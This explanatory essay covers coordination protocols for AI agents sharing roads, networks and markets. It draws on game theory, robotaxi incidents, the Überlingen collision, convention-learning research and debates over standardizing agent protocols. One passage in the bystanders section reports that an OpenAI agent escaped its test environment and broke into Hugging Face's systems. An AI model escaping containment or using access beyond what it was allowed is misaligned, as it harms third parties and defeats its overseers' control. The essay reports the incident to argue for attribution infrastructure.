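# Coordination protocols for AI agents that share infrastructure with people

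## Shared infrastructure, conventions and protocols

On 6 November 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a customary manoeuvre for clearing debris. Officers steered into the gap to stop it, and the agency had no contact with Waymo before or afterwards, according to Potter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*.

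Roads, shipping lanes, radio spectrum, financial markets and the open web are shared infrastructure because many parties use them at once and can get in each other's way. People made the rules and customs of all five for other people, assuming that users could recognise a police officer or understand a hint. AI agents, which are machine systems that choose their own actions, now use all five as well. Coordination protocols are the agreed messages and responses that let agents and people share such a system without colliding, jamming or blocking one another. Engineers call the narrower task of preventing such interference deconfliction.

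### Coordination games and conventions

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road with no markings. Each can keep to her own left or her own right. If both keep to the same side they pass safely, and if they choose differently they crash. Game theorists write this as a table, with the first driver's payoff before the second's:

| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
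| **First driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First driver keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two oncoming drivers choosing a side of the road are playing a coordination game. They do equally well if both keep right or both keep left. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, which means that neither driver can do better by switching sides alone. Drivers who chose at random would crash half the time, so each needs a reason to expect the other to choose a particular side. If passing safely is worth 1 and crashing is worth 0, a driver who believes that a fraction q of oncoming traffic keeps right has an average payoff of q for keeping right and 1 − q for keeping left. She should therefore keep right whenever q is above one half. Once most traffic keeps right, a newcomer, whether a person or a machine, has the same reason to do so as everyone else.

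The philosopher David Lewis built a definition of convention on games like this one in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regularity R in how a population behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if five conditions hold:

1. Everyone conforms to R.
2. Everyone expects the others to conform.
3. People's preferences over the possible combinations of actions are about the same.
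4. Everyone wants universal conformity to R, given that all but one at most are conforming.
5. Some rival regularity R′, which nobody could follow at the same time as R, would command the same preference if people were following it instead.

The conditions must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. Driving on the right in the United States is a convention by this definition. Condition 5 reflects that the choice is arbitrary, since driving on the left would have worked as well. Lewis's final definition is looser and allows occasional exceptions.

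*The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) defines a convention as an equilibrium that everyone expects in an interaction that has more than one equilibrium. Conventions are valuable because they save people from bargaining. Without one, two approaching drivers would have to get out and negotiate which side to drive on. Young also gives an example of neighbours settling on different conventions. New South Wales and Victoria had different railway gauges, so until late in the twentieth century every train between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical switch on the way.

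Many encounters involve more conflict of interest than the narrow road. Suppose two cars reach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each driver would rather go first. Going first is worth 2, waiting while the other car goes is worth 1, and both drivers get nothing if both go or both wait. If they cannot signal and each chooses at random, the equilibrium is for each to go with probability 2/3. They then fail to coordinate five times in nine, and each averages 2/3. A traffic light that favours each side half the time raises the average to 3/2, and neither driver gains by ignoring the light while the other obeys it. This is called a correlated equilibrium. The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argue that conventions in general are correlated equilibria.

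Lewis's definition also excludes some customs that are important on shared infrastructure. The economist Robert Sugden's example is the custom that whoever already holds a thing keeps it and others back off. This custom is stable because a fight would hurt both sides. But each party would prefer that the others backed off even when custom did not require it, so condition 4 fails. Other customs are less stable because a party gains in the short term by breaking them, and only the prospect of retaliation or punishment prevents this. In ordinary usage all of these are conventions, meaning regular ways of acting that people follow because they expect others to. Lewis's stricter test is still useful because it identifies the conventions that last without enforcement.

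### Written rules, unwritten customs, protocols

Both law and convention determine which side of the road to use, but much of the rest of driving follows unwritten norms. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review of research on how drivers interact, distinguishes legal norms from social ones. It finds that traffic law often doesn't specify what to do, and that drivers often break the law, for example by exceeding the speed limit on highways. Some slight violations improve traffic flow, and a car that kept strictly to the law might confuse the people around it. Customs also vary from place to place. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), which draws on interviews with experts, gives the example of cyclists, whose norms differ between the Netherlands and the United States.

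Unlike a custom, which is tacit, a protocol explicitly lists the messages that the parties may send and how each should respond. Two prominent protocols for software agents are Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, introduced in late 2024, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from 2025. According to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), a Model Context Protocol server offers tools, data and prompts, and an agent connects to the server as a client to use them. Agent2Agent covers how agents should deal with each other, which is outside the Model Context Protocol's scope. According to *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), it defines how one agent discovers another, negotiates permissions, exchanges structured messages and manages long-running tasks.

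Agents that agree on how to exchange messages still need rules about who may give orders to whom. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes this point about Agent2Agent, which relies on existing security mechanisms to establish who an agent is and what it may do. Giving one agent legally meaningful authority over another therefore takes separate arrangements. Similarly, a car with a perfect radio link to a patrol car would still need a rule about whether to obey it.

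Agent2Agent is an agent-to-agent protocol. Agent-to-human protocols let people direct, question or identify an agent, or let the agent signal to people. One example would be a way for a police officer to order a driverless car to pull over. A protocol becomes a standard when a recognised body publishes it so that independent makers can build to it.

### Why the stage of deployment matters

How much any of these protocols can do depends on who meets whom. If a share p of users are agents and meetings are random, both parties are agents with probability p². One is an agent and the other a person with probability 2p(1 − p), since either party can be the agent. Both are people with probability (1 − p)². Di, Chen and Talley (2019) use these shares in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*.

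| Agents' share of users | Agent meets agent | Agent meets person | Person meets person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04% | 3.92% | 96.04% |
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |

At a 10% share, 18 of every 19 meetings that involve an agent also involve a person, so agreements among agents hardly matter yet compared with how agents deal with people. A fivefold rise in the share, to 50%, multiplies agent-agent meetings by 25. Mixed meetings peak there, at half of the total, and agent-agent meetings overtake them once the share passes two thirds. Wide deployment begins at some point as the share grows, when agents are common enough for their joint behaviour to change how the infrastructure works.

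Traffic researchers and industry bodies reason in the same way. *Effect of Autonomous Driving on Traffic Breakdown in Mixed Traffic Flow* (2020) treats almost every automated car as surrounded by human drivers when only 2% of cars are automated, because the chance of several in a row is negligible. In ITS Digest's *Performance-Based Standards Needed for V2V Communication*, the trade association ITS America assumes that the usefulness of radio links between cars grows with the square of the share of cars that have them. On that assumption, whoever fits the first ones would get little benefit from them.

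Di and colleagues go on to multiply each share by the probability of a crash in that type of meeting and add up the results:

total crash rate = (1 − p)² × P(human, human) + 2p(1 − p) × P(agent, human) + p² × P(agent, agent)

A protocol between agents can improve only the last term, while a better way for agents and people to read each other improves the middle one. The crash probabilities may also shift as p rises, because people adapt. In Di and colleagues' model, human drivers could become less careful if they thought the road had become safer. An earlier analysis they cite suggests that pedestrians may step out in front of driverless cars because they trust the cars to stop.

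The weak part of the calculation is its assumption that meetings are random, because fleets cluster in particular areas. If a city has two districts with equal traffic and no traffic between them, and all the agents are in one, where they make up 20% of users, they are still 10% of users citywide. But agent-agent meetings are 4% of meetings in that district and 2% across the city, instead of the 1% expected if meetings were random. The difference grows as the agents become more concentrated. The effects of wide deployment can therefore appear on a few streets long before the citywide average suggests them. The model also assumes that every car is either fully automated or not automated at all, and Di and colleagues acknowledge that many real cars fall in between.

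### Four kinds of failure

An agent can misread a convention by mistaking a signal for something else or missing it. Everyone involved may want the same outcome, as on the narrow road, and still fail to reach it because one party does not know what the others expect. Better perception would help, and so would signals that are easier for machines to detect.

Agents can clog a system without misreading anything, because actions that are acceptable individually can block it when combined. For example, a few dozen cars can close a district if they all stop at once, even if each is just being cautious because it is unsure. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, mentions videos of Waymo cars halted at intersections during a power outage, and Potter mentions a passenger who reported being stuck behind a cluster of them for 50 minutes. Testing one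 car at a time probably wouldn't predict this, because the blockage comes from many cars stopping together.

The clearest case of conflicting instructions from two authorities comes from aviation. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people aboard, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. The air traffic controller noticed the danger late and gave his instructions only 43 seconds before impact, according to Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots*. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend. The Tupolev's collision-avoidance device told them to climb, while the Boeing's told its crew to descend. The Tupolev's pilots followed the controller and the Boeing's pilots followed their device, so both aircraft descended.

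The devices' instructions would have produced one of the good outcomes in the payoff table, with one aircraft above and the other below, but one crew followed the air traffic controller instead. German investigators concluded that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the devices. But the pilots' guide to the system called it a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller came first, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an aviation blog's account of the investigation. The International Civil Aviation Organization gave the device precedence in November 2003, according to the same account. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic body, makes an exception only for fundamentals such as hitting the ground, as FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports. Because the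 conflicting instructions went to human pilots, the accident is evidence about missing rules of precedence and tells us little about machine judgement.

Finally, an agent can understand a signal and still disregard it because its goals differ from those of the other parties. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a failure to cooperate miscoordination when the agents share a goal and conflict when their goals differ. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that the remedy depends on this distinction. Shared conventions and communication standards can reduce miscoordination, but they do little about an agent that gains by deviating, whatever its safety training. The argument assumes that agents maximize their own utility, which is a poor description of a program that follows a fixed list of rules. With such a program, the company that runs it is usually the one that stands to gain. In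 either case, the remaining option is to change the payoffs through penalties, exclusion or a technical barrier.

### Which systems count as agents

An agent here is any machine system that chooses its own actions on shared infrastructure, whether by fixed rules or by behaviour learned from data. Examples include a trading program that sells when a price crosses a threshold, a radio that changes channel when it detects a radar, driverless cars, crewless ships, and web agents built on language models. The cockpit device at Überlingen was not an agent in this sense, because it only advised the pilots, who flew the aircraft themselves.

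Much of the longest experience, especially in markets and radio spectrum, comes from the simple end of this range, and its lessons apply unevenly to learned systems. Clogging and conflicting authority depend mostly on how many parties there are and who commands them, so lessons from rule-based programs should hold up fairly well. Lessons about misreading and disregard carry over less well, because these failures depend on how the machine works internally. A radio with a fixed detection threshold does not interpret gestures or reason its way to an exception. A learned system may handle a signal its makers never listed, or fail on one they thought it could handle. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also notes that software is easy to copy, so one mistake can appear across a whole fleet at once. The day before the incident on Interstate 280, three Waymo cars drove into the same closed construction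 zone on Highway 101.

People who work on coordination protocols disagree about what agents should follow and when to make it a standard. Agents could follow the rules and customs that people already use, protocols designed for machines, or the instructions of a coordinator that assigns each user its time, space or frequency. If a standard is set early, makers can still change their designs easily, but there is little evidence about how agents interact in large numbers. Waiting allows that evidence to accumulate, but makers may by then have built incompatible systems, as railways did when they adopted different track gauges.

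## The view that agents should follow the rules people already use

The least disruptive approach is for agents to follow the rules and customs people already have, with no new protocol. A driverless car, for example, would drive as a good human driver does, and the people around it would not have to learn anything new.

### The case for conformity

The case has four premises:

1. People cannot be retrained at scale. A company can update its whole fleet overnight, but nobody can do that to a city's pedestrians, some of whom are children or visitors.
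2. Existing rules carry safety knowledge. Many of them are responses to accidents, as with the rule of precedence that followed the Überlingen collision, and an engineer who drops one may not know which hazard it prevents.
3. One set of rules keeps liability clear. In Britain "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the government's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, so a court could ask the same question about a machine.
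4. An agent that fits in needs nobody else's cooperation. The first such car is useful on its first day, unlike the first car with a radio link.

The British government holds a version of this view. Its *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, would require self-driving cars to obey traffic law, speed limits and the Highway Code, and to be predictable by "behaving in a way other road users understand". The standard is a careful and competent human driver, which is higher than the average driver because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. A draft United Nations regulation uses the same standard. The safety charity RoSPA called alignment with existing rules such as the Highway Code "a sensible start". The consultation was open until 9 September, and the principles should go to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers'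 association.

In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018), Lerer and Peysakhovich, two researchers at Facebook, wanted agents that "adapt to people (rather than requiring people to adapt to them)".

*Automated vehicles* cites Waymo's peer-reviewed finding of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles. This is good evidence that a machine can drive safely among people under the present rules. But crash statistics are a poor measure of clogging, since they don't include cars that block a junction without hitting anything.

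### How an agent can acquire a convention

Engineers can write a rule into the software, such as "stop if a pedestrian is waiting at a zebra crossing". Inspectors can check the rule, but this method covers only what somebody has written down. The agent can instead learn by observing people. In the simplest form, behavioural cloning, it copies the actions people took in recorded situations. This can pick up unwritten customs, but it needs a lot of data and copies bad habits along with good ones.

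Training agents in simulation costs less than training them in the real world. In self-play, copies of an agent train against each other until they reach a Nash equilibrium. Self-play works very well for chess and Go, where an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. But in a coordination game, it may settle on an equilibrium that people don't use. For example, simulated cars can learn never to hit each other while all driving on the wrong side of the road.

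Lerer and Peysakhovich's remedy is to add a small sample of behaviour from the group that the agent will join. During training the agent maximises

expected reward + λ × Σ log(probability of taking each observed action)

where λ sets the weight of the sample. The narrow-road game shows why a little data can be enough. If 45% of simulated drivers start on the right, everyone's best response is to go left, and training ends there. If observations switch a further 10% of drivers to the right, the start rises to 55% and the same process ends on the right. The set of starting points that lead to a convention is its basin of attraction. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that, in games where one player's move towards a convention makes it more attractive to the other, observations never shrink that basin and the right ones enlarge it.

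They tested the method in three games:

- **Traffic.** Ten agents crossed a grid, gaining 1 point for each goal reached and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, some groups came to drive on the left and others on the right. Twenty observations, two per agent, were enough to put a newcomer on the correct side. Cloning from the same 20 observations failed.
- **Language.** A speaker used 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, which allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible codes. Pairs that had trained separately could not communicate. Cloning was enough for the speaker but failed badly for the listener, who did well with the combined method.
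- **Stag Hunt.** Each agent could collect plants worth 1 point alone, or catch a stag worth 5 to each if both reached it together. Ordinary self-play never found joint hunting. With a moderate number of observations of a hunter, the combined method often did.

The observed society in all three games consisted of other trained agents, not people. Driving on the left or right is also a single binary choice, and a city has many other driving customs. Lerer and Peysakhovich assumed a stable convention that nobody gains by breaking, which excludes customs that depend on enforcement.

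*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) takes a different approach, for cases where the agent has no observations of its partner at all. Suppose two strangers must each pick one of ten levers. Nine give 1 point if both pick the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained by self-play each settle on one of the nine, but separately trained agents match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both can single out without prior agreement. Other-Play trains each agent with a partner whose view of the game has been randomly relabelled, so the agent can't rely on arbitrary choices and learns to pick the 0.9 lever.

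Hu and colleagues then used Hanabi, a cooperative card game scored out of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints.

| Training method | Average with training partner | Average with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an added card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
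| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Twenty people recruited from a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The trial was small, but the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three.

Other-Play would not help an agent choose a side on the narrow road, because left and right are symmetrical, but a handful of observations would show the agent which side people use. Other-Play suits situations where there is no established custom or the agent cannot observe it.

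It also needs a list of the game's symmetries, which is hard to compute. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoids the list by training a series of agents, each responding to the one before it. This gave competitive results, including with a bot built to play like a person. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead learns the symmetries, counting any transformation that leaves the expected score about the same. Agents trained on 11 of these averaged 23.59 in Hanabi when paired with transformed copies of themselves. All of this work is still far from the conditions agents would face on a street.

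### Where law and custom differ

"Follow the existing rules" is a clear instruction only where law and custom agree. Pedestrians have the right of way at marked mid-block crossings, but many drivers do not yield and some speed up to discourage them, according to research reviewed in *Vehicle yielding probability estimation model at unsignalized midblock crosswalks in Shanghai, China*. A self-driving car programmed with the written rule would stop, but one that had learned from those drivers might not. Customs also vary from place to place. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes residents of Rome calmly crossing through traffic while tourists hesitate at the kerb.

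Speeding is a harder case because the British draft requires cars both to keep to the limit and to behave as other drivers expect. Where everyone else is driving ten miles an hour over the limit, a car cannot fully do both. The draft gives priority to the law, since it states that any human driving data should come from drivers who "follow traffic rules". This keeps illegal habits out of the training data, but it also removes evidence of what surrounding drivers will do. One respondent to the government warned that people may drive more aggressively around a car they find too cautious.

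The premises of the case therefore conflict. Clear liability favours the written law, because a maker whose car speeds deliberately has little defence after a crash, while fitting in without anyone's cooperation favours custom. The phrase "careful and competent" doesn't settle the conflict, because members of the public in government workshops found it ambiguous and the earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition.

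The premise about retraining is too strong, because cities did retrain pedestrians when cars arrived, though it took decades and the force of law. Beutler (2018), in *AVs pedestrians and cities*, writes that pedestrians and motorists fought over the streets in the early 1900s, and that by the late 1920s the invention and outlawing of jaywalking had settled the dispute in favor of cars. Beutler, a planner, agrees that driverless cars must conform to the "safety, comfort, and expectations of people outside the vehicle". He still wants rules beyond traffic law, because otherwise pedestrians might need to know the brand of an approaching car before stepping into the street.

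### The crossing game

People may also retrain themselves, in ways that the designers of a polite car would not choose. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, treats a crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first and the worst outcome is that neither gives way. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the pedestrian's first:

| | Car keeps going | Car yields |
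|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | −100, −20 | 2, 1 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the car keeps going with probability q, crossing is worth 2 − 102q to the pedestrian and waiting is worth q. She should cross only if q is below 2/103, or about 2%. Few human drivers yield that reliably, so she waits, even where she has the right of way. If she knows that a driverless car always yields, q is zero and she crosses whenever she likes. Millard-Ball expects such cars to be slow in dense city centres and more people to walk and cycle instead.

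The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* points out that the result depends on pedestrians being able to tell which cars are driverless. Suppose human drivers keep going one time in ten and driverless cars never do. A pedestrian who cannot tell them apart should start crossing freely only when driverless cars exceed about 81% of traffic. If she can recognise them, she can exploit even the first one on the road. Beutler's proposal that driverless cars must identify themselves would therefore make them easier to exploit.

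Clear liability makes this worse. Volvo and Google said they would accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles, and *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, concludes that the companies would therefore have to design cars that avoid all contact with pedestrians.

Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In the *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* experiment, participants crossed more boldly in front of automated vehicles when human drivers posed the greater risk, and some said they did so "without hesitation".

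One reply is to penalise the pedestrian or cyclist. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, model a cyclist who gets a payoff of 20 for riding across in front of a stopped driverless car and 3 for waiting while the car also stops. The car always stops, so the cyclist rides. They then add a fine of 15 for riding, raise the payoff for waiting in front of a stopped car to 15, and change the car's payoffs so that it prefers to go when the cyclist waits. In the new equilibrium, the cyclist waits and the car goes. The fine alone would not produce this result, because the payoff for riding would be 20 − 15 = 5, which is still more than 3. Drivers' and cyclists' real preferences may not change in the ways the model assumes. A new fine also changes the rules for people, which having agents follow existing rules was supposed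 to make unnecessary.

Another reply is to build a car that doesn't always yield. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested one with 27 people, who made 20 crossings each. The vehicle and the pedestrian repeatedly chose between a slow and a fast speed as they approached the same point. The vehicle became more likely to yield as the gap closed, but never certain to, so a small threat remained. In encounters where the two were on course to meet, the pedestrian eventually won 57% of the recorded decision points and the vehicle won 43%, whereas a car that always yielded would have won none.

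The trial had to be gentle, so the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, participants had to take small steps, and a person on board could cut the power. Participants behaved as if a collision were about as bad as a three-second delay, which nobody would do on a real road. The operator made three emergency stops, and the people involved said they had been deliberately testing the operator. They pushed ahead because they trusted something to stop the vehicle, as Millard-Ball predicted, though on a small scale. Human drivers use the threat of a collision every day, but a company that programmed that threat into a car would have trouble defending it to a regulator.

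People also probably don't calculate as these models assume. In *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023) linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator and had 32 pairs of people negotiate crossings. A model of imperfect human reasoning predicted who went first with 70% less error than the standard equilibrium model at marked crossings and 67% less at unmarked ones. All the drivers were human, so the study doesn't show how people treat a car that they know will stop. The results give reason to distrust exact figures such as the 2% threshold above, but not the direction of the incentive.

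### What the view predicts

If following people's existing rules is enough, most failures should come from agents misreading situations or local habits, and these failures should become rarer as perception improves and makers gather local data. A self-driving car that moves to a new city should need data on how people there drive, but no new signs or radio links. Robotaxi incidents should resemble a learner driver's mistakes, and an international code for crewless ships should be able to leave the collision rules unchanged.

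It would count against this view if clogging got worse as agents became common, even though each agent obeyed the rules. It would also count against it if an agent perceived an officer's gesture correctly and still needed a separate channel to find out what the officer wanted. A city could also test Millard-Ball's prediction from the crossing game, that people will step out in front of recognisable driverless cars more often each year and that those cars will lose time in busy districts compared with human drivers on the same streets.

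## The view that protocols should be standardized before wide deployment

Proponents of early standardization want makers, authorities and other users of shared infrastructure to agree on how agents communicate with each other, and how people identify and direct them, before agents become common. They think that relying on agents to follow people's existing rules, which would require no new agreements, leaves too much to chance. They argue that no single firm will start a protocol, because it is of little use until others adopt it, and that private choices made early become hard to undo. They also argue that deploying agents first would expose bystanders to harm in a trial they never agreed to, and that small pilots miss failures that occur only when there are many agents.

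### Why adoption can stall at zero

Suppose a radio that lets vehicles warn each other costs 50 and is worth 200 × s to its owner, where s is the share of other vehicles that have one. Buying is worthwhile only when s is above 25%. The first buyer loses the full 50, and someone who buys when s is 10% loses 30. If everyone had the radio, each owner would gain 150, but if everyone waits for the others, nobody buys. Everyone buying and nobody buying are both equilibria, as with the two sides of the narrow road.

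Economists call this a network effect. According to Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005), people tend to adopt such products too little because the price doesn't reflect the benefit to other users. In the example, each new owner gets 200s herself and adds a total of 200s to the value of the radios others already have. Her purchase therefore benefits the group once 400s exceeds the radio's cost of 50, which happens when s passes 12.5%. Between 12.5% and 25%, another radio would benefit the group overall, but its buyer would lose money.

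A mandate or a subsidy can raise adoption past the threshold. If the law required the radio in all new vehicles, the remaining owners would benefit from buying one once those vehicles made up a quarter of traffic. With a subsidy and 1,000 vehicles, a government would have to pay the first buyer about 50, steadily less to each later buyer, and almost nothing to the 250th. The subsidy would total about 6,250, compared with a gain of 150,000 when everyone has the radio.

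A shared standard solves a different problem, which is incompatibility between brands. Suppose 40% of vehicles have a radio, split evenly between two incompatible brands. Each owner can reach only 20% of vehicles, so the radio is worth 40, which is less than it cost. With a common standard it would be worth 80, and more people would buy one. But the first buyer would still have nobody to talk to, so a market that starts from zero may need both a standard and an initial push to get people to buy.

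The claim that no single firm will start is too strong. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol without any mandate, and its rival OpenAI adopted it within months. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) report in *From TCP/IP to MCP* that the protocol had over 70,000 potential servers by February 2026, about 15 months after its launch. The internet took about two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts. The threshold for adoption is low because an agent needs only one useful server for the protocol to be worthwhile.

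*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* makes a more careful version of the claim. Companies have good reason to build communication protocols because these make their agents more useful and bring in revenue. But they may supply too few tools for reporting and monitoring incidents, which the report suggests could justify government support.

### Lock-in

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) is the classic economic account of how early choices persist. It showed that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, chance events can commit an economy to one that is not necessarily efficient. Ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily move the economy to another.

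The radio example shows why. Suppose everyone owns the old radio when an incompatible one appears that also costs 50 but is worth 300 times the share of others who have it. In an empty market, the new radio would need a share of only 17%. But anyone who switches now gives up the old network, which is worth 200 × (1 − s). Switching therefore pays only if

300s − 50 > 200(1 − s)

which means that s must be above 50%. The better radio has to win half the market before any one owner has a reason to change.

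Several internet protocols were widely deployed before they were secure, and the fixes spread slowly. Engineers had a standard for encrypted web connections by 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted ones by default, according to Bucknall and colleagues. They credit the eventual change to free certificates, browser warnings and a US government requirement for federal websites. The protocol that directs traffic between networks lets any network claim a route to any other, and in 2008 a Pakistani internet provider that was trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that networks have still been slow to adopt a version that makes these claims verifiable.

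Agent protocols show early signs of the same thing. One study that Bucknall and colleagues cite tested Model Context Protocol servers that used a particular method of registering clients, and found a flaw in 96.6% of them. The protocol's maintainers moved to another method in November 2025 but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work.

Control can become entrenched too. Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The foundation's charter limits its top membership tier to eight companies, and all eight places are filled. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter for the first three years. Bucknall and colleagues don't allege that anyone has abused this power. The foundation has also brought competing companies together, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol joined it in August 2026. *Towards a Trustworthy and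 Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) describes the main agent protocols as complementary layers. If that's right, a split into incompatible camps is less likely than the radio example suggests, but a few companies would still control the layers.

### Bystanders and small pilots

In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but it had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic and ask it to intervene. The two companies worked out what had happened only when their separate investigations connected, according to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026). Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that human attackers are also hard to trace, but agents act at machine speed and can do harm that no operator intended.

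Delay can also harm bystanders. If driverless cars cause far fewer serious injuries than human drivers, as Waymo's figures suggest, then delaying them until a standard is ready would lead to injuries among people who never agreed to wait. Lack of consent is therefore a better argument for giving bystanders a way to stop an agent or complain about it than for delaying the deployment of all agents.

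Small pilots miss some failures because agents rarely meet each other when there are few of them. Suppose one in every 1,000 meetings between agents goes wrong. If agents are 1% of users and meet others at random, each agent will encounter the failure about once in 100,000 meetings. If agents are 50% of users, each will encounter it about once in 2,000, and because there are also 50 times as many agents, the failure will be 2,500 times as common overall. A pilot with ten cars also can't produce a jam that takes 20.

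An experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* shows how agents that work well alone can fail together. Researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to move left, which the report gives as the Indian convention. In simulated traffic, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

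This is good evidence that agents need a common convention, but weak evidence that they need one before wide deployment. The researchers deliberately taught the models incompatible rules, and they found the problem with only two agents. The models are also several generations old. According to the report, better communication should solve many such problems, except where agents must decide in a split second or can't easily exchange messages.

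### What the proposals would require

Chan and colleagues give the most detailed list of what to build. They propose nine kinds of "agent infrastructure", meaning shared systems that are separate from the agents, as traffic lights are separate from drivers.

| Function | Tool | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Link an agent or its actions to a person or company |
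| | Certification | Let others check claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use |
| | Agent IDs | Identify each running copy of an agent |
| Interaction | Agent channels | Separate agents' traffic from other traffic |
| | Oversight layers | Let a person or a trusted system review and reject actions |
| | Inter-agent communication | Give agents common rules and systems for messages |
| | Commitment devices | Enforce agreements, for example by holding money in escrow |
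| Response | Incident reporting | Collect reports of harm from people and agents |
| | Rollbacks | Undo an agent's actions |

The threshold problem affects some of these tools more than others. Agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, and a communication protocol is useful only if other parties also use it, but oversight layers and rollbacks help even the first company that installs them.

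Chan and colleagues want researchers and companies to start building, with government help where the market falls short, but they don't ask anyone to delay deploying agents in the meantime. They take no position on which tools should come first, and they suggest that some could wait until agents are more capable. They come closest to setting a deadline when they discuss agent channels. Websites could attract agents to a separate channel while agents still struggle with pages designed for people, but the channel would lose this appeal as agents got better at using those pages.

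*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* goes a little further and recommends testing agents together as well as alone, setting security standards for safety-critical uses, and setting minimum interoperability standards so that users don't become locked in to one supplier. It also considers restrictions on deployment, but leaves open what they should contain and whether they are feasible.

Among the more recent proposals, *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026), by the engineers Roberto Morabito and Mallik Tatipamula, comes closest to putting standards first. They want robots, drones and vehicles to be interoperable and secure "from day one", because such machines can stay in service for decades while AI models change within weeks. But they also warn against standardizing designs before anyone understands the long-term effects.

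Standards bodies are mostly trying to catch up with agents already in use. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he calls for open standards to prove that a person authorised an agent's purchase and to set limits on it. He presents this as a condition for growing safely, but notes that agents are already booking travel and completing purchases. NIST, the US standards agency, has its own agent standards programme. Its *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) similarly argues that agents need a strong identity foundation as companies rapidly deploy them. Bucknall and colleagues want protocol developers to build in security early, but warn that formal standard-setting may be too slow to keep up.

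None of these papers says that deployment should wait for a finished standard. That stricter view also assumes that delay is less harmful than having to fix a bad protocol already in wide use, which the papers don't try to show.

### Minimal and full standards

One objection is that nobody yet knows enough to write the standard. The history of Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), the main competitor in the 1980s to the protocols that now run the internet, supports this objection. International committees set out to specify OSI completely before anyone had built it, with support from the European Community and large vendors such as IBM. The specifications became so complex that compatible products were hard to make. By the early 1990s, many of the committees were organising their work by email over the internet, as Bucknall and colleagues recount.

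The best reply is to separate minimal standards from full behavioural ones, which would cover how an agent acts, such as how long a car should wait at an unclear junction. A minimal standard would cover only what other people need to deal with the agent: who is responsible for it, how to stop it and whom to contact. Even without predicting how thousands of cars will interact, people can know that a police officer may need to reach the company that runs them.

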